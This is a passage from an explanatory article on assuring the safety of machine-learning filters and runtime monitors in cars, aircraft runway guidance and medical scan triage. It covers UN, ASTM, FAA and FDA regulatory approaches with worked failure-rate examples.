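Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI. A filter that kept learning inside each car would probably breach it, while one that developers retrain, test and release as a new version presumably would not.

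It is less clear how large a change must be before an approved system needs a fresh review. UN vehicle regulations normally require the manufacturer to notify the authority of a change to an approved type, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval. A document on how to interpret the new rules may help. According to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, it could be adopted in March 2027, some weeks after the regulation itself takes effect. Inside Global Tech reported that the scope of safety-case documents was still one of the drafters' open questions in February 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

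In the United States, the safety case remains voluntary at the federal level. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, asked for comments on the template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case as one possible chapter.

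Beuse and Lieu argued in 2023 against making safety cases compulsory, because companies might treat them as a formality. A manufacturer that adds a filter could do this by adding a row for it, attaching its test report and leaving the old collision evidence under the top claim. The document would look complete. The UN drafters deliberately chose the safety case over fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes session reports in which a co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail criteria. Whether this approach catches a badly revised argument depends on the assessors.

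### Runtime assurance for aircraft

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard practice written with unmanned aircraft in mind, describes how to put a simple guard around a complex component. The design, called runtime assurance, is closely related to the Simplex architecture. When a safety monitor finds that the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, a switch transfers control from the complex function to a recovery function.

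Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay inside a fenced area. The drone flies at 20 m/s, the monitor and switch take 1.5 seconds to hand control to the recovery function, and the recovery function can turn the drone with a radius of 80 metres. If the drone heads straight at the boundary, it travels 30 metres before the turn begins and another 80 metres towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. The monitor's trigger point must therefore be at least 110 metres from the boundary, with more room for wind and position errors. Engineers can calculate this distance without knowing anything about the controller.

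The practice requires the runtime-assurance parts to meet the level of rigour that a safety assessment of the aircraft assigns them. This resembles giving the filter grade D and the planner QM, and it has the same difficulty if the monitor is a neural network. A developer could treat a learned filter as part of the complex function and put a simple, verified monitor after it. The learned filter would improve everyday behaviour, but the safety case would not rely on it at the boundary.

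Under F3269, a recovery function can be a human or an action as simple as a return to base, but not every flight task has one available.

### A runway system where stopping the output is no safer

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The report isn't FAA policy. Three cameras, on the nose and each wing, feed three identical units. In each unit, a filter removes unsuitable images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

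The filter checks the input image rather than the output estimate. If it rejects an image as unlike the training data, that unit produces no output.

Paul and colleagues rate both possible failures, no steering and wrong steering, as catastrophic, whether or not a pilot is there to take over. An aircraft rolling at 35 m/s with its heading 5 degrees off drifts sideways about 3 metres a second, so on a runway 30 metres wide it goes from the centre line to the edge in roughly five seconds. In the terms used for the car, the fallback hazard of giving no output is close to 1. A filter in a single unit would be useless, because it could only replace wrong steering with no steering, which is also catastrophic.

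The filter is worthwhile because two other units remain when it rejects an output. Suppose each filter leaves its unit without an output in 1 landing in 100. If the rejections are independent, all three units fail in 1 landing in a million. If fog causes all three to reject together in 1 landing in 1,000, the steering fails at least that often. Aviation authorities conventionally expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so both rates are far too high. Each false alarm also leaves only two estimates to compare, and if those disagree, the flight management system has no majority to follow.

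Another limit of a filter that looks for unfamiliar images is that it can miss familiar ones on which the network performs badly. Paul and colleagues used a public set of simulated images and a small network that other researchers had trained on about 179,000 of them, showing morning, afternoon, night and cloudy scenes. In tests, the network's error score was 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other three conditions. A quarter of the training images showed night scenes, so the filter would have no basis for rejecting them as unfamiliar.

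The simulated camera was also on the right wing. A safety case would need evidence from the nose and the left wing before the same network could be used there. Sorting the results as the engineer did for the planner would reveal this gap immediately, because each result would be labelled with the camera it came from.

Paul and colleagues organise their safety argument around three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing guidelines don't fit:

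- Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs.
- Correctness means that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm.

An input filter that rejected every unfamiliar image, as specified, would have Correctness, but it would still lack Intent if the dangerous errors came from familiar night images.

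### Suppressing a medical finding

Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect bleeding in head scans. Of 10,000 scans, 500 show a bleed. The model flags 475 of those, along with 950 normal scans. Radiologists complain about the false alarms, so the developer adds a classifier to check each flag. It suppresses 60% of the false flags but also 4% of the correct ones.

| | Original model | With suppression |
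|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 475 of 500 (95%) | 456 of 500 (91%) |
| Normal scans flagged | 950 of 9,500 (10%) | 380 of 9,500 (4%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 33% | 55% |

The filter greatly reduces the device's false alarms, but 19 more patients with a bleed go unflagged. Blocking the planner's output led to a stop, which was usually safer than a bad trajectory, so a filter seemed only to help. That argument is reversed for this device, because blocking its output means no alert is raised, and a missed bleed is the dangerous error.

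The danger of suppression depends on the device's approved use. If the model only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, a radiologist still reads all 10,000, and the 19 patients wait longer. If the hospital relies on the model to decide which scans a specialist sees, those patients may go undiagnosed.

The developer could instead send doubtful flags to a clinician. The classifier would refer 589 cases to the clinician, 570 false flags and 19 bleeds. If the clinician recognises 18 of the 19, the device loses only one bleed, but the clinician has 589 extra scans to read. This estimate assumes that the clinician judges each scan independently. Someone who sees the label "probable false alarm" several hundred times, and finds it right in 97% of cases, may start to agree with it, so the developer has to test clinicians with the label on the screen.

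### How the FDA treats the change

Many imaging devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA regulations require a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use.

Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a new submission is likely if the change could significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use, if it introduces a risk of significant harm that the existing device does not effectively control, or if it adds a new control for such a risk. The suppressing classifier probably needs a submission on the first two grounds. A classifier added only to make the device safer could still need one on the third.

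The developer can avoid a separate submission for a change it foresaw. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The plan goes into the marketing submission for the device, and the developer may later make the changes it describes without asking again. It has three parts, which for this device might contain the following:

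| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Add a classifier that suppresses false flags for bleeding, with the same scanners, patients and intended use |
| Modification protocol | The data, the training method, the tests, the pass marks, and how users learn of the update |
| Impact assessment | More missed bleeds against fewer false alarms, effects on the rest of the device, and how the tests control the risks |

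The plan might require 95% confidence that the classifier suppresses at most 2% of correct flags. To pass, the developer would need to test at least 149 correctly flagged bleeds if the classifier suppressed none, or 236 if it suppressed one. The classifier in the example suppressed 19 of 475, so it would fail, and the developer could not release it under the plan.

A plan can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. If the cleared device has no plan, or its plan covers only retraining the original model, the developer has to follow the ordinary rules to add the classifier. The developer can include a plan for later versions of the classifier in any new submission. Neither guidance document has a specific rule for a second classifier that overrides the first. Changing the device from ordering the queue to deciding which scans a specialist sees would fall outside any plan, because a device changed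 under a plan has to keep its intended use.

Car developers could usefully borrow one practice from the FDA's approach, which is to set acceptance criteria before there are any results and have someone outside the company read those criteria.

### How far the method carries over

| | Car passing a van | Aircraft on the runway | Scan for bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Stop, slow or finish the last plan | The other camera units, or a pilot if there is time | A radiologist's ordinary reading |
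| Time to act | A second or two | A few seconds | Minutes to hours |
| Learning the true outcome | Simulation, since nobody sees what a rejected trajectory would have done | Accurate position measurements on each landing | Expert readings and later scans |

The last row has the largest effect on how hard the evidence is to gather. When a filter rejects a runway image, the aircraft still has a position and heading, which a precise satellite receiver could record, so the engineer can label rejected images as reliably as accepted ones. In a scan archive, a reader can find a bleed even if the software suppressed the flag, provided that somebody reads the suppressed cases too. At the rates in the example, about 3,100 scans would yield the 149 correct flags, whereas the planner needed 3 million decisions to produce 299 unsafe picks.

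The method for sorting the old claims is the same for all three products. In each case, the classifier is also measured on the outputs of the model it will serve, because a classifier that suppresses another company's false alarms well may suppress this model's correct flags. The same failure-rate formula applies, but with a different hazard for the fallback. For the scans, that hazard also varies by patient, since an hour's delay matters far more for a large bleed than for a small one.

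Shared failures are a concern in all three fields. The three runway units use the same network, so different camera positions protect against a dirty lens but not against a gap in the training data. Two imaging models trained at one hospital may both fail when the hospital replaces its scanner.

The car and the aircraft need closed-loop testing because each output changes the next input. For the scans, the developer can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same archive. That comparison leaves out the radiologist, who may read unflagged scans more quickly once the flags become more trustworthy. The bounds for re-rankers don't apply to the runway system or the scan model, since neither produces multiple candidate outputs, but they would apply to a model that drew several outlines of a tumour and used a scorer to choose one.
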